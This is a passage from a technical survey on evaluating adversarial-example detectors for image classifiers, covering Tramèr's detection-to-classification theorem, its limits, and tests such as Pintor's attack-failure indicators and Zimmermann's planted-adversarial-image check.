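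Suppose that a detector for CIFAR-10 catches 95% of attacks within 8/255 at a false positive rate of 5%, and that its classifier mislabels 7% of clean images. These figures are ordinary for the field. The system would then be robust on at least 100 − 7 − 5 − 5 = 83% of images at 8/255, and the theorem would give a classifier that is robust on 83% at 4/255. That would beat the best CIFAR-10 classifier known in 2021 among those trained without extra data, which was robust on about 79%.

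Tramèr did this calculation for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier more robust than any then known, usually by a wide margin. The table shows five of the 14, all of which appeared in earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
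| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis scoring | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The figures are this high mainly because most of the 14 papers tested fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. That is right for any paper that calls its detector robust, but a little unfair to one that claims only to catch attackers who don't know about the detector, since the theorem doesn't cover that claim.

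Some of the papers did use detector-aware attacks, but these were probably too weak. A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had an implied accuracy of 56% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 4.0, while the best known classifier had only 10% accuracy at half that budget. Their MNIST test allowed an L2 change of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. With that budget, an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real picture of an 8, which no detector could distinguish from an unaltered image.

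Passing the check is no proof of robustness. *The Odds are Odd* passed it, and stronger attacks later broke that detector anyway.

The check gives very different results for two of the retrained detectors. For Lapid and colleagues' six CIFAR-10 detectors, the formula gives robust accuracies of 81% to 89% at 16/255, which would imply that classifiers could reach the same accuracies at 8/255. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites 66.6% as the best result then known at 8/255, and the robust classifiers compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) scored between 27% and 64%. Lapid and colleagues' attacks were most likely too weak, as their own results at different budgets also suggest.

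For Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, the formula gives only about 30% at 8/255 under PGD, so the claim is plausible but modest. Some classifiers in *VanillaBench* labelled about twice that share correctly under attack at the same budget without any detector, although the attacks were different.

#### Defences with proofs

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a given budget can succeed on a particular image, so weak attacks can't inflate their scores. Tramèr compared two of these on CIFAR-10. The detector had a proven accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the detector had 32% and the classifier 33%. The detector thus withstood changes about twice as large at nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem and its converse suggest.

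### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that building a robust detector would also solve a problem on which progress has been slow, but it doesn't rule one out. A detector could also be useful without beating the best classifiers, since doubling the distance covered helps when a system can tolerate rejecting images.

The largest gap is computing time, because a fast, robust detector might exist even where every equally robust classifier is too slow to use. Closing it would require a fast way to turn a detector into a classifier, and Tramèr doubts that the search method could provide one.

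The proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The L2 and L∞ norms do, but the size of a printed patch doesn't. If one attacker puts a sticker in the top left corner of an image and a second adds another in the bottom right, the combined change can't be made with one sticker of twice the size. The theorem therefore doesn't cover detectors for patches.

It also doesn't cover a defender who learns from the images under test. Palumbo and colleagues studied this approach, known as transduction, in which the defender receives a batch of unlabelled test images, some possibly altered, and fits the model to them before answering. Combined with rejection, transduction achieved a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with the earlier best of 66.6%.

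Palumbo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to combine rejection with learning from the test images. For data on which a perfect classifier could withstand changes of up to 2ε, learning from the test images guarantees good results against attacks of size ε, and adding rejection raises this to 3ε. However, their method may not find a model that meets the conditions for these guarantees. It also fits a model to every batch, which is very different from attaching a small detector to a frozen classifier.

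### Was the attack strong enough?

When a detector survives an attack, either the detector is robust or the attack was too weak, and the detection rate alone can't tell the two apart. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six warning signs that an experimenter can check automatically:

- The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it.
- The loss jumps around when the image changes very slightly.
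- The attack found an adversarial image along the way but returned a different image that fails.
- The loss was still falling when the attack stopped.
- The attack works on a simplified copy of the defence but not on the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image.

The third problem affected PGD in the four most widely used Python attack libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The fifth is the usual fault in tests of detectors, where the simplified copy is the classifier without its detector. The sixth is the clearest sign that the attack itself is at fault, because an attacker with no limit on changing the image could replace it with a completely different one.

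Pintor and colleagues stress that an evaluation with none of these signs may still be wrong, since a better attack may exist. Automatic checks can also miss the faults they look for. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for testing robustness, flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but 12 is too few to estimate how often it would miss others.

#### Planting an adversarial image

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a more direct test. They modify the defence so that an adversarial image certainly exists, then see whether the original evaluation finds it. For each clean image, the test has four steps:

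1. Make many randomly altered copies inside the perturbation budget, and at least one at its very edge.
2. Keep the classifier's hidden layers, but replace the final layer with one that has only two classes.
3. Train the new layer to put the clean image and the inner copies in one class and the edge copy in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the clean image and record whether it finds an image in the second class.

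An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Random guessing serves as a control, because a test that can be passed by guessing is too easy to be informative.

A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted image is one the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version by luck if the detector seldom flags images near the clean image. In the inverted version, the planted image is one the detector flags, and the attack must find a flagged image. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

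Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of them detectors. Stronger attacks have since broken all 13, and 11 of the evaluations failed the test. The other two were flawed but passed. In one, the attack worked, but the experimenters ran it with the classifier's predicted labels instead of the correct ones, a mistake the test can't detect. In the other, the test was too easy.

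One of the failures was the evaluation of a detector that reads the classifier's activations. The attack used in that evaluation ignored the detector and found the planted image only 26% of the time in the regular test and 63% in the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a detector-aware attack that scored 99%. The detector's robust accuracy fell from the 99% reported in the original paper to below 12%.
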